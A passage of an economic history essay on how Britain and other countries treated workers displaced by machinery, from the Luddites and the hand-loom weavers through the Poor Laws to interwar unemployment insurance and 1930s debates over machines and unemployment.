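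Parliament responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made destroying stocking frames punishable by death. The law of 1769 had protected mills, but the frames usually stood in small workshops and homes. The poet Lord Byron was one of the few members to object, asking whether the government would "erect a gibbet in every field". The act passed easily. In January 1813 the authorities in York tried and hanged seventeen Luddites within a week, fourteen of them on a single day, for an attack on a mill and the murder of a manufacturer. Both crimes had carried the death penalty before the new act.

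The army's role was also exceptional. Frey and Rahbari point out that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites outnumbered the force Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. But Britain was at war with Napoleon, and Smith attributes the deployment to fear of sedition as well as to the Luddites' violence. Parliament had already outlawed trade unions in 1799 and 1800.

The state had also hanged rioting textile workers before the Luddites. After a crowd in Wiltshire attacked looms and a clothier's shop during a dispute over pay in 1738, the authorities hanged three ringleaders. A decade earlier the government had treated wage rioters leniently, brought both sides together and passed a law based on their agreement. So how governments treated crowds depended on more than their attitude to machinery. In the Luddite years the government wanted to protect property and prevent rebellion,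 and defending machines served both purposes.

Repression did not immediately end machine-breaking. Crowds in Wiltshire attacked fly-shuttle looms in 1816 and again in 1822, and the Swing riots broke out in 1830. But manufacturers found it easier to install machines than before. Shearing frames spread quickly in Trowbridge after 1816. A rotary cutter followed between 1825 and 1830 and displaced more workers, apparently without disturbance. Some finishers still worked by hand even after 1840.

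### Austria, France and China

Austria took the opposite course. At the start of the nineteenth century, Francis I blocked the construction of new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, the review of Frey's book. Britain's rulers feared unrest as continental monarchs did, but they sent soldiers against the crowds and did not restrict the machines. So fear of unrest alone cannot explain which side a government takes.

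Francis did not have to answer to a body like Parliament, where the commercial class Frey describes had influence. Vickers and Ziebarth put more weight on Parliament's ability to change old rules when circumstances changed, and the repeal of 1809 is a good example. But the same flexibility would have let Parliament impose bans, and they acknowledge that it could have given in to established interests. The influence of the commercial class helps explain why Parliament used that flexibility to change the laws in the manufacturers' favour.

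In France, woollen workers also destroyed the machines at Saint-Sever in July 1789, and workers in China were still smashing imported sewing machines in the late nineteenth century. Frey and Rahbari cite economic historians who think such resistance helps explain why China industrialised late. These attacks are weaker evidence about governments than the Austrian ban, because they show how workers reacted to machines, not how officials responded.

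By 1812 Britain had changed how it dealt with machines, more than a century before the New Deal. The change was not permanent everywhere, since some governments limited machines again in the 1930s. It also left British shearmen worse off, at least in law. The old statute had protected their work imperfectly, but until its repeal in 1809 they could ask a magistrate to enforce it. After that, a shearman who lost his work to a machine had no legal way to stop the machine, and if he became destitute he could turn only to charity or his parish.

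## What Britain's displaced spinners, weavers and farm workers received

Machines also took work from three groups much larger than the shearers: the women who spun yarn at home, the hand-loom weavers who turned yarn into cloth, and the farm labourers who threshed grain in winter. Between 1780 and 1841 Parliament heard a great deal about their distress but passed no law to compensate or retrain them. Most of the public help they received came from their parishes.

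### Hand spinners

Around 1770 some 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women and children, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand. Schneider (*Past & Present*, 2026) estimates that they made up 8 per cent of the population. Spinning probably employed more people than any other work outside farming. Women fitted it around the harvest and other jobs, so they relied on it most when farms had no work for them. Machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, replacing hand spinners first in cotton and later in wool and flax.

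Schneider uses three surveys to trace what happened to women's work. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and found plenty of work for women, with spinning in more than half the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden's study of the poor found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. The third survey came from a royal commission on the Poor Laws, which reported in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Another 19 per cent, partly overlapping with the first group, said the work was seasonal.

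The surveys covered different places, so Schneider also compares the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

These replies are good evidence that work disappeared, but they cannot show how many women were unemployed, because parishes described the work available without counting the women who wanted it. Only about one parish in ten in England and Wales replied, and the people answering often paid for poor relief themselves, which gave them a reason to stress its causes. Arable farms were also hiring fewer women, as Humphries and Schneider point out in *Stranded Spinsters* (2018), so spinning machines did not cause the whole shortage of work. Still, some parishes mentioned the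 loss of spinning even though the commission had not asked about it.

The factories replaced few of the lost jobs. In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technologies had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Britain had about 21 million people, so women and girls held roughly 100,000 of these jobs at most. The spinners of 1770 had died by then, so the comparison mainly measures work that their daughters and granddaughters never had.

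The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond were more optimistic, writing that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners because weaving offered them work (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). This may be true of Lancashire, where cotton weaving was booming, but women had spun in almost every part of the country. Early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote places. They paid about twice what hand spinning had but had few jobs for men, so a labourer's family could not easily move there. Many mill owners employed parish orphans instead.

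In 1780 Parliament investigated the distress that spinning machines had caused in Lancashire, but according to Humphries and Schneider the national government then did nothing. Families that lost a spinner's earnings had to live on the husband's wage or, if that was too low, apply to the parish for relief.

### How the Old Poor Law made up lost earnings

Under the Old Poor Law, parish officials called overseers collected a property tax, the poor rate, and decided who received help. They could give money, food or work. Most recipients got relief at home, which contemporaries called outdoor relief. A family had a legal right to relief from only one parish, so moving away to look for work was risky.

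In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, the magistrates of Berkshire met at Speenhamland, near Newbury, and set a minimum family income that rose with the price of bread. When a loaf weighing nearly nine pounds cost one shilling (twelve pence), a labourer was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence for his wife and for each child. If the family earned less, the parish paid the difference. Many parishes in the south and east of England used similar scales or gave allowances to large families, though practice varied widely.

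A couple with three children was therefore entitled to 9s a week. If the husband earned 7s and the wife earned 2s by spinning, the parish paid nothing. If she then lost her spinning work to a mill, the parish owed the family 2s, and nobody had to establish why she had lost it. If the price of the loaf then rose to 1s 4d, the family's minimum rose to 11s 4d and the parish's share to 4s 4d.

Spending on poor relief grew rapidly, and Humphries and Schneider write that many people understood the loss of spinning to be one of the reasons. Because each parish raised its own money, the places that lost the most work had to charge the highest local taxes. The allowance kept families fed but didn't help anyone into a new trade, and employers could cut wages knowing that the parish would make up part of the loss.

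### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating the crop with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable (Caprettini and Voth, 2020, *Rage against the Machines*). A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and women and boys could operate it.

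In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. By 22 September magistrates near Canterbury were reporting midnight attacks by a gang of more than 200 people, according to a letter in The National Archives' *What caused the Swing Riots in the 1830s*. The unrest took its name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of 1830.

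Labourers had other grievances in 1830. The harvest was poor, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers once kept animals. News of revolutions in France and Belgium also unsettled the countryside. To isolate the effect of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth located them using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official surveys of farming. The advertisements usually offered a farm with a machine for sale or listed a manufacturer's customers. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent where they found a machine and 13.6 per cent where they did not.

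That comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type, which labourers' anger could not affect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they had fewer riots in 1830–32. Soil type had made no significant difference to unrest before 1830. Caprettini and Voth estimate from these differences that one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

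The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is strong, but the estimate is probably too high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one. If the data include about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each actual machine is closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

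Alternative work seems to have reduced the anger. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in more remote ones. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as tentative, and they lacked the data to test how much discontent with poor relief contributed.

Some magistrates sided with the labourers. A notice in The Peel Web's *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830* shows local magistrates blaming the disturbances mainly on threshing machines and low wages, and advising farmers to stop using the machines. But Lord Melbourne, who became home secretary in November 1830, told magistrates that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. Soldiers put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of these and transported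 nearly 500 people to Australia.

The riots may nevertheless have slowed the spread of machines. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting rates fell for decades in the areas that had rioted. This finding is less secure than the link between machines and riots, because the conclusion of the 2020 article does not repeat it.

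### The workhouse reform of 1834

Parliament changed poor relief but did not restrict threshing machines. The government set up a royal commission on the Poor Laws in February 1832. Its leading figures were Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist who opposed wage supplements, and Edwin Chadwick, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. They argued that such allowances lowered wages and discouraged work.

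The commission could point to parishes that had already refused outdoor relief. *The Industrial Revolution* says that Southwell in Nottinghamshire stopped giving it to people fit to work and cut its poor rates from £2,006 in 1820 to £517 in 1823. These figures show that ratepayers saved money, but not whether the people who lost relief found jobs. In the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, Senior and Chadwick criticised people who wanted "the cure of an inveterate disease, without exposing the patient to any suffering".

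The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions, each under an elected board of guardians. Three commissioners in London supervised the boards. The reformers wanted people fit to work to get relief only in a workhouse, where officials separated husbands, wives and children and kept conditions worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. The labourer who earned 7s had received 2s a week under the Speenhamland scale. Under the new principle he would get nothing while he kept his job, and if he gave it up, his whole family would have to enter the workhouse to get relief.

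The reform was less complete in practice because many guardians, especially in the northern textile towns, continued to give outdoor relief. Even so, national spending on poor relief fell from about £7 million in 1832 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because good harvests made bread cheaper.

The commission's survey contained reports that spinning had disappeared, yet its main remedy was to make relief harder to obtain. Even if the reform was an active response to industrialisation, as Vickers and Ziebarth suggest, in practice it weakened the passive response already available to displaced workers.

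The reformers expected labourers to move to places with more work, and officials helped some southern families reach the northern factory districts. Humphries and Schneider call these efforts "desultory". They add that the New Poor Law could not replace spinning, which had offered women flexible work at home almost everywhere.

### The rise and fall of the hand-loom weavers

Hand-loom weavers at first gained from the machines that ruined the spinners. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. Power looms were not yet good enough to weave all this yarn, so it had to be woven by hand. A loom was cheap and weaving was easy to learn, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. Between 1780 and 1800 weavers reportedly earned as much as 40s for a four-day week.

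Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the best available figures for what happened next in cotton.

| Date | Hand-loom weavers | Average weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no reliable average | very few |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| 1830–33 | about 240,000 | 6s 3d | at least 100,000 |

A weaver's average weekly wages bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the early 1820s. These are estimates, because weavers worked at piece rates and their output varied, but several independent sources also show a decline. The number of weavers kept growing while their pay collapsed, so the harm would not have shown up in a count of jobs.

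Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse in hand weavers' earnings to the power loom, but the timing suggests that it had other causes as well. Earnings had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when power looms wove only about 15 per cent of the cloth, assuming each did the work of three hand looms. The trade was overcrowded, and 56,000 more people had entered it since 1806. Power looms had a greater effect during the 1820s as they improved. By the middle of the decade, a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver, which left little chance that earnings would recover.

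The historian David Landes thought many weavers stayed because they valued their independence over higher factory pay. They also had few alternatives, since cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820 and no other industry was growing fast enough to take the rest. Brown (1990) finds that when hand-loom weavers are included, living standards among cotton workers in north-west England improved only in the 1840s.

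### What Parliament told the weavers

The weavers asked mainly for a legal minimum wage. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that the Commons had discussed a minimum-wage bill sympathetically in 1795, and in 1808 a witness told a committee that many small manufacturers around Blackburn wanted one. But the committee unanimously called the idea "wholly inadmissible in principle". In 1811 another committee considered a wider set of proposals, including limits on the number of workers and on labour-saving machines. The committee objected in its report, in Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), that the same arguments could once have stopped the hand loom. It also warned that limits on entry might trap workers in a trade that no longer had work for them.

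By 1827 officials openly acknowledged the power loom's role. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, part of that year's report by the Select Committee on Emigration, attributes the weavers' distress to a slump in trade that struck during the change to power looms. The committee insisted that a commercial country should protect such inventions, but it accepted that other trades were too full to take the weavers. It also reported that some of the poorer ratepayers in the cotton districts now needed parish help themselves.

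The committee proposed paying for weavers to emigrate to North America. A relief charity offered £25,000 if others would provide £50,000, and the committee calculated that the total would settle more than 1,200 families, or between 6,000 and 7,000 people. Even if all of them had been weavers, the plan would have removed less than 3 per cent of the weaving workforce. Parliament never adopted the committee's wider programme of state-aided emigration.

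A new select committee took evidence in 1834 and 1835, after petitions with more than 112,000 signatures. It confirmed the distress and attributed it to machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that had made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign competitors, and price-cutting among manufacturers. It recommended a bill, drafted by the mill owner and MP John Fielden, under which manufacturers in each district would have set minimum rates of pay. Only 15 of the committee's 67 members voted for the report.

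Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers* records the debate in which the Commons refused, by 129 votes to 41, even to let John Maxwell introduce the bill. Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, said that a minimum wage would remove none of the five causes and would have to spread to every other trade. John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, warned that more expensive hand-woven cloth would give manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. He also said that officials in Lyon had fixed silk weavers' pay, but employers had evaded the rates and the dispute had ended in an armed uprising.

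Bowring's economic argument was strong for plain cloth, which power looms already wove much more cheaply. It was weaker for fancy cloth in small quantities, since people still doubted in 1840 that machines would ever weave it. It also did not apply to the proposal of another MP, William Gillon. He pointed out that Parliament had just granted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and he challenged the government to offer the weavers the same. A grant would have compensated the weavers without making their cloth more expensive, but slave owners had far more influence in Parliament.

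In the debate, Maxwell quoted the evidence of a man who had been a weaver for forty years. His pay had fallen from about 26s a week to 5s 6d, and he expected to end up under the New Poor Law. Hansard also records that in December 1837 Fielden gave the Commons the results of a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester. After paying for rent, fuel, soap and candles, they had 10½d a week per person for food and clothing. Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, replied that in one district the number of families without work had fallen from 275 to 76 since August. Both accounts could be right, because a weaver could work fifteen hours a day and still not earn enough to live on.

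By then the Commons had voted for a royal commission on the hand-loom weavers. Poulett Thomson had opposed it because he thought it would raise false hopes. Nassau Senior served on this commission too. Its final report, in 1841, concluded that there were too many weavers for the work available and that fixing wages would only drive more work away. It favoured general measures such as cheaper food and better schooling. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a commissioner's view that the weaver's best friends would "advise and assist him to transfer his labour to other channels of industry".

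Weavers did get some local help. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an official report of 1840 on a cloth district in the West of England where distressed weavers had received road work, plots of land, charity and parish relief. Some moved permanently into outdoor work, but the district still had a third more weavers than it needed, even though power looms were rare there.

Moving into the factories was harder than the commissioner's advice implied. In the 1837 debate Charles Hindley, another MP, complained that weavers in the cotton districts had asked the mills for work for themselves and their children, without success. Government agents had already arranged contracts there for farm labourers.

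## How far unemployment insurance had spread before 1930, and what the slump did to it

In 1841 a royal commission advised Britain's hand-loom weavers to find other work. In 1911 Parliament passed a law that paid some workers a weekly benefit while they were unemployed, and by 1927 most of the industrial countries of Europe had similar laws. These laws are the best evidence that the turning point came before the 1930s. But the governments that passed them were mostly worried about slumps, seasonal work and returning soldiers rather than new technology, and several cut benefits during the Depression, when workers needed them most.

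### From the unemployed to unemployment

For much of the nineteenth century, officials tended to blame unemployment on the character of the unemployed. Most economists thought people were out of work because wages were too high, according to LSE's post on war and insurance. Both views implied that unemployment benefits would only make matters worse.

The trade depressions of the 1880s weakened this belief because they put many steady workers out of a job at once. In 1886 Joseph Chamberlain, the British minister in charge of poor relief, urged towns to employ such men on public works so that they would not have to apply to the parish for relief. The social reformer William Beveridge later made the change explicit. He called a draft of his book *The Unemployed: An Economic Question* around 1905, but published it in 1909 as *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry*. He left workers' character out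 of the analysis and considered only able-bodied people who were looking for work.

Beveridge argued that industries keep a reserve of labour. If ten wharves each need 50 men on a slow day and 100 on a busy one, and each keeps its own 100 men waiting nearby, 1,000 men depend on the port. But the wharves are never all busy together, so they might never need more than 750 men. At least 250 would be idle every day, however hard-working they were. In the United States, the economist Henry Seager also treated irregular demand for labour as the chief cause of unemployment in *Social Insurance*, and pointed out that New York's factories employed fewer people in January than in October.

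If this was the problem, state employment exchanges could send idle men from one wharf to another, and insurance could support them between jobs. Parliament set up exchanges in 1909. Neither remedy offered much to workers whose trade was disappearing, since an exchange could not have found a hand-loom weaver more work in his trade.

### The insurers' objections and two Swiss experiments

Insurance experts had doubts about covering unemployment, partly because of moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. Workers who receive benefits may search less hard for a job, and employers may dismiss people more readily. In 1904 the director of a Swiss life insurance institute argued that most unemployment, unlike most accidents, was "caused willingly and deliberately by employees or employers", as Obinger and Schmitt report in *Unemployment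 insurance in the Global South since 1950* (2021).

The experts also worried about what economists now call adverse selection, which occurs when the people most likely to claim are the most likely to join. Suppose a fund pays 10 francs for each week out of work. Half of its members lose one week a year and half lose five, so the fund must charge each member 30 francs a year. Members with steady jobs pay 30 francs and get back 10. If they leave, the fund has to charge everyone else 50.

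Bern's voluntary scheme of 1893 covered only winter unemployment, so it attracted mainly building workers and unskilled labourers, and the city had to rescue it with public money. St Gallen made insurance compulsory in 1894. This kept workers with steady jobs in the fund, but they resented paying for men who claimed every winter, and the scheme collapsed two years later.

St Gallen's failure is better evidence that compulsory insurance needs political support than that unemployment was uninsurable. One small city was a poor test of insurability, because a single bad winter could put many of the scheme's members out of work together.

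Swiss voters also rejected a national proposal that included unemployment insurance. The 1894 initiative called for a right to adequately paid work, and its measures included unemployment insurance, shorter hours, free job placement and protection from unfair dismissal, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. Only 19.8 per cent voted for it, according to the federal statistical office (BFS) in *Volksinitiative «zur Gewährleistung des Rechts auf Arbeit», Abstimmung vom 03.06.1894*. Support reached 36.7 per cent in the city of Basel but only 7 per cent in rural Appenzell Innerrhoden. Because the proposal went far beyond insurance, the vote is only a rough guide to what people thought of insurance.

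### Subsidies in Ghent, compulsion in Britain

Workers had been insuring one another for decades. The Committee on Economic Security, which prepared the American law of 1935, traced the practice to a plan in Basel in 1789 and to a society of English steam-engine workers that paid its unemployed members in 1824. But workers' contributions alone were too small to pay for adequate benefits.

In 1900 the city of Ghent began adding public money to the benefits that unions paid, with conditions on who could claim, how much and for how long. Each union knew which jobs were open in its trade and had to pay part of every claim itself, which reduced moral hazard. The scheme also avoided much of the usual opposition because employers did not have to contribute, farmers did not have to pay for townspeople, and the unions kept control of their funds.

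Other European cities copied the system, and France (1905), Norway (1906) and Denmark (1907) adopted it nationally. It did little for workers without a union, and few people joined the early national schemes. Norway's covered 9,000 workers in 1907, Denmark's 105,000 in 1910 and France's about 50,000 in 1913. German cities were still debating what to do when war broke out. The Bremen Senate's *Versicherung gegen Arbeitslosigkeit* (February 1914) reported on insurance and on whether the city could reduce unemployment by changing the timing of public works.

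Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 was the first national law to make unemployment insurance compulsory. It covered about a tenth of the labour force, in six trades with unstable employment, including building, shipbuilding and mechanical engineering. Workers, employers and the state each paid a fixed contribution, and a worker who had contributed for 26 weeks before losing a job could claim 7s a week for up to 15 weeks a year, after a six-day wait (Luzardo-Luna and Paker, *Economic Relief in Recession*, 2024).

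These rules answered the insurers' objections. Because the scheme was compulsory, workers with steady jobs could not leave it, while the low benefit, the waiting period and the time limit gave people a reason to look for work. An employment exchange could also test a claim by offering the claimant a job. But the same rules meant the scheme did little for workers who had lost their trade. A worker could receive at most £5 5s a year, and the act did not cover cotton, where machines had ruined the hand-loom weavers.

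### How the war enlarged the British scheme

In 1916 the British government extended insurance to 1.4 million workers in munitions and related industries. After the armistice it feared mass unemployment among discharged soldiers and munitions workers, so it introduced a temporary "out-of-work donation". The donation paid more than the ordinary benefit and required no contributions. It set a standard that was hard to abandon, and in 1920 Parliament raised benefits and extended insurance to 11.75 million workers. The law still left out farm workers and domestic servants, whose risk of unemployment the government considered low.

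The enlarged scheme soon faced far more unemployment than its designers had expected. The unemployment rate averaged over 10 per cent between the slump of 1921 and the Depression. Luzardo-Luna and Paker attribute this partly to the damage the war had done to export industries and partly to the policy of returning to gold at the pre-war exchange rate, which pushed prices down. Coal, textiles and heavy manufacturing lost the most jobs.

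Many workers used up their benefits, and governments repeatedly changed the rules to let them keep claiming. From 1920, people without enough contributions could get "uncovenanted" benefit if they were genuinely looking for work. A 1924 law allowed further payments to workers who had made 30 contributions in the previous two years, and a 1927 law relaxed that condition. Between April 1928 and November 1931, benefit had effectively no time limit. An insured cotton worker whose mill had closed for good could then draw it for years, provided officials accepted that the worker was genuinely looking for a job. Officials applied this test more strictly after 1924 and 1927, then relaxed it considerably in 1930.

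By 1931 this scheme had largely replaced poor relief as the main support for people out of work. Officials authorised 1,973,000 claims for unemployment benefit that year, while the poor-relief authorities supported only 59,000 people on account of unemployment. Each parish had once paid for its own poor, but the national fund could use contributions from London to pay benefits in South Wales. Insured British workers now had a different kind of support, and most of this change happened between 1911 and 1928.

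### The spread of insurance after 1914

Elsewhere the main expansion also came before the Depression. The table shows when countries passed their first national laws, according to Obinger and Schmitt.

| Period | Country and year |
|---|---|
| Before the First World War | France 1905, Norway 1906, Denmark 1907, Britain 1911 |
| First World War and its aftermath | Netherlands 1916, Finland 1917, Spain and Italy 1919, Austria and Belgium 1920, Czechoslovakia and Luxembourg 1921, Poland and Switzerland 1924, Bulgaria 1925, Germany 1927 |
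| Great Depression | Sweden 1934, United States and Yugoslavia 1935, South Africa 1937, New Zealand 1938 |
| Second World War and its aftermath | Canada 1940, Australia 1944, Greece 1945, Japan 1947 |

Sixteen of these 25 countries introduced unemployment insurance before 1930, and only five did so during the Depression. The table leaves out Ireland, which inherited the British scheme, and the Soviet Union, whose 1917 law was mostly not put into practice before the government abolished it in 1930. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1935) counted 18 foreign countries with unemployment insurance laws, eight of which were compulsory, and found that all but two of the systems had come into effect after the First World War.

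Germany adopted unemployment insurance late, although it had pioneered compulsory sickness insurance and pensions in the 1880s. It introduced means-tested relief for the unemployed in 1918 and replaced this in 1927 with a contributory scheme similar to Britain's. *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany* argues that the First World War influenced the 1927 law indirectly. During the war the government had involved unions in mobilising labour and had greatly expanded social assistance, which prepared the way for insurance. According to ScienceNordic, even authoritarian governments in Germany and Austria had to recognise trade unions to prevent unrest at home during the war.

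### The statistical case for war

Obinger and Schmitt (2019), in *Total war and the emergence of unemployment insurance in western countries*, compared Western countries year by year to see whether those that suffered more from war were more likely to adopt unemployment insurance. Their index of suffering combined war deaths and injuries as a share of the pre-war population, fighting or occupation on home territory, and the length of the war.

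They found that war made countries clearly more likely to adopt unemployment insurance, but only in the two years after it. With other factors held at their averages, a country that had stayed out of the fighting had a 2.3 per cent chance of adopting insurance, compared with 19.6 per cent for one that war had severely damaged.

This supports the idea that the severity of a war mattered, but severity explains fewer of the cases in the table than the grouping suggests. Italy, Austria and Belgium passed their laws within two years of the armistice. Germany introduced means-tested relief in 1918, but its insurance law came nine years after the war. Spain introduced a scheme in 1919 even though it had been neutral. Each country can adopt its first scheme only once, so the analysis is based on a small number of events.

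It is also hard to say which effects of war led to the laws. Besides putting people out of work, war gave governments new taxes, labour ministries and employment exchanges. Labour shortages strengthened the unions, and governments feared revolution when armed men came home. Left-wing parties could use all these conditions to push for insurance. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, acknowledge that such mechanisms are often hard to separate.

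International pressure is another possible cause. The peace treaty created the International Labour Organization, which recommended unemployment benefits at its first conference in 1919. This advice went to neutral countries as well as those that had fought. In a later study, Obinger and Schmitt find that the organisation's activities influenced the spread of insurance outside the West after 1950, which suggests that such advice can matter.

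In their broader study of welfare laws, Obinger and Schmitt conclude that the world wars explain the timing of major reforms better than economic development or type of government does. But nearly all the countries they studied were industrial by 1914, so development might have little effect on timing among them and still be necessary for a country to adopt insurance at all.

### Were any of these laws a response to machines?

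Obinger and Schmitt do not list machinery among the causes of these laws. Parliament chose the trades for the 1911 act because their employment was unstable, and it enlarged the scheme in 1920 because it feared unemployment after the war. Obinger and Schmitt were looking mainly for the effects of war and economic crisis, so they may have passed over politicians who mentioned machinery. Even so, the design of the British law suggests that it was meant for interruptions of work. Its drafters expected most claimants to return to their trade within 15 weeks.

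The schemes could still help workers displaced by machines. A British shipyard worker who lost a job to a new tool had the same claim as one laid off between orders. Insurance was therefore a passive response to technology, as the Old Poor Law had been, but it gave workers a firmer right to the money. British benefits served displaced workers best after 1928, once the government had stopped enforcing a time limit on them.

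### Cuts during the slump

How a country responded to the Depression depended partly on whether it already had a costly unemployment insurance scheme. Sweden and New Zealand had no national scheme, and mass unemployment helped supporters of one to pass a law. In Britain, Germany and Austria, which already had schemes, mass unemployment raised spending on benefits while contributions and tax revenue fell.

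British cuts began in the summer of 1931 with the Anomalies Act, which made it harder for married women and seasonal workers to claim. In August the Labour government fell after its ministers split over reducing benefits. The National Government that replaced it cut standard benefit by 10 per cent, raised contributions and restored a limit on how long people could claim. It also introduced a means test for "transitional" benefit, which went to people who had exhausted their insurance rights or had paid too few contributions. Luzardo-Luna and Paker report that these changes excluded 800,000 people from the system.

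The cut in the benefit rate was less severe than it looks, because prices had been falling for years. The means test did more to change the character of the scheme. Workers who had recently lost a job could still claim by right, while those who had been out of work for long had to pass the test, which many found humiliating. Workers whose old jobs had gone for good were especially likely to face the test, so Britain was again treating them much as the Poor Law had.

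Parliament reversed part of this in an act of June 1934, which it consolidated with earlier legislation the following February, according to the Committee on Economic Security. The government restored the old benefit rates, and in 1936 it extended insurance to farm workers. But it kept the means test for people who had no insurance rights left, which a new national body, the Unemployment Assistance Board, applied.

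Germany began cutting benefits even earlier. Luzardo-Luna and Paker write that budget problems led the government to reduce their level and duration in 1928, only a year after the new law. Right-wing governments in Germany and Austria then made harsh cuts during the Depression, which added to the political extremism that ended democracy in both countries. Italy's Fascist government had already dismantled its scheme in the 1920s, before the slump.

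Other countries expanded support for the unemployed in the 1930s and 1940s. In Denmark, left-wing and farmers' parties worked together to make benefits more generous in the 1930s. Norway replaced its voluntary system with compulsory insurance in 1938 and covered ten times as many workers. Canada also passed a law, but its federal scheme was found unconstitutional in 1936. Agreement to change the constitution came only with the Second World War, and compulsory insurance followed in 1940. Australia's federal government also gained new powers during the war and introduced tax-funded, income-tested benefits in 1944.

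The date of a country's first scheme can reveal little about who was protected. South Africa's 1937 law copied much of the British system but covered only eight industries and excluded Black African workers.

### How much British benefits reduced poverty

Britain spent £249 million on unemployment benefits from 1930 to 1932. To estimate what this achieved, Luzardo-Luna and Paker collected men's wages in 100 industries across England and Wales for each month from 1928 to 1932. They matched the wages to unemployment rates and calculated what a typical worker in each industry or county could expect to earn:

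E = w(1 − u) + Bu

Here w is the weekly wage, u is the unemployment rate and B is the weekly benefit. If the wage is 50s, unemployment is 20 per cent and the benefit is 15s, expected earnings are 43s, compared with 40s without the benefit. The gain is largest where unemployment is high, and it is a bigger share of income where wages are low.

By this measure, inequality without benefits would have been 32 per cent higher between counties and 9 per cent higher between industries. County Durham and South Wales gained the most, while London gained little. In 1931 unemployment was 32.4 per cent in Wales and 12.2 per cent in London, so a flat national benefit sent more support to the places that had lost the most work.

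Benefits reduced poverty by less than was needed. In 1931 average expected earnings, including benefits, were below Luzardo-Luna and Paker's family poverty line in 68 per cent of industries. Without benefits, the share would have been 83 per cent. By 1932 every county's average was below the line even with benefits. These shares are probably too high, because Luzardo-Luna and Paker say the line is for a couple with two children, but their figures show that it is for a couple with three. The line for two children would be about 12 per cent lower. The figures are also averages for industries and counties, so they do not show how many families were poor.

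The calculation may also overstate what benefits achieved. It assumes that people without benefits would have received nothing, although many would have turned to poor relief. It leaves out any effect of benefits on willingness to work, which economists have debated since Daniel Benjamin and Levis Kochin argued in 1979 that generous benefits had raised interwar unemployment. It also assumes that every unemployed man received the full benefit, even in 1932, when the means test had reduced or stopped payments to many of the long-term unemployed.

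## Did machines cause the unemployment of the 1930s?

Vickers and Ziebarth consider the unemployment of the 1930s cyclical, but many Americans who lived through it blamed machines. The federal Bureau of Labor had already called mechanisation the essential reason for unemployment in depressions in its first report, in 1886, according to *The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009). This idea revived in the late 1920s, before the crash, and lasted until the Second World War.

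### The case against machines

In October 1927 The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* reported that American factories employed about 10 per cent fewer workers than in 1919. Railways, mines and farms were also losing workers, and the writer doubted that shops and sales offices had enough jobs for those displaced. Nobody could check, because the country had no reliable unemployment figures. The article called for public employment exchanges and unemployment insurance, and asked what business leaders would tell workers if another crisis came. In February 1928 the *New York Times* published "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", with graphs showing that factories needed fewer and fewer workers per unit of output.

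A committee that Herbert Hoover had chaired was more cheerful. According to Time, its report on 1922 to 1929 was mainly about prosperity, with exceptions such as coal, cotton and grain. But trade unionists were worried. *Unemployment in the United States*, the record of a congressional hearing in 1930, includes a calculation that factories had produced 42 per cent more goods over the previous decade with 585,000 fewer workers. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, told the hearing that each new light-bulb machine had put 992 men out of work, but when a congressman asked, he said he would "certainly not" prohibit such inventions.

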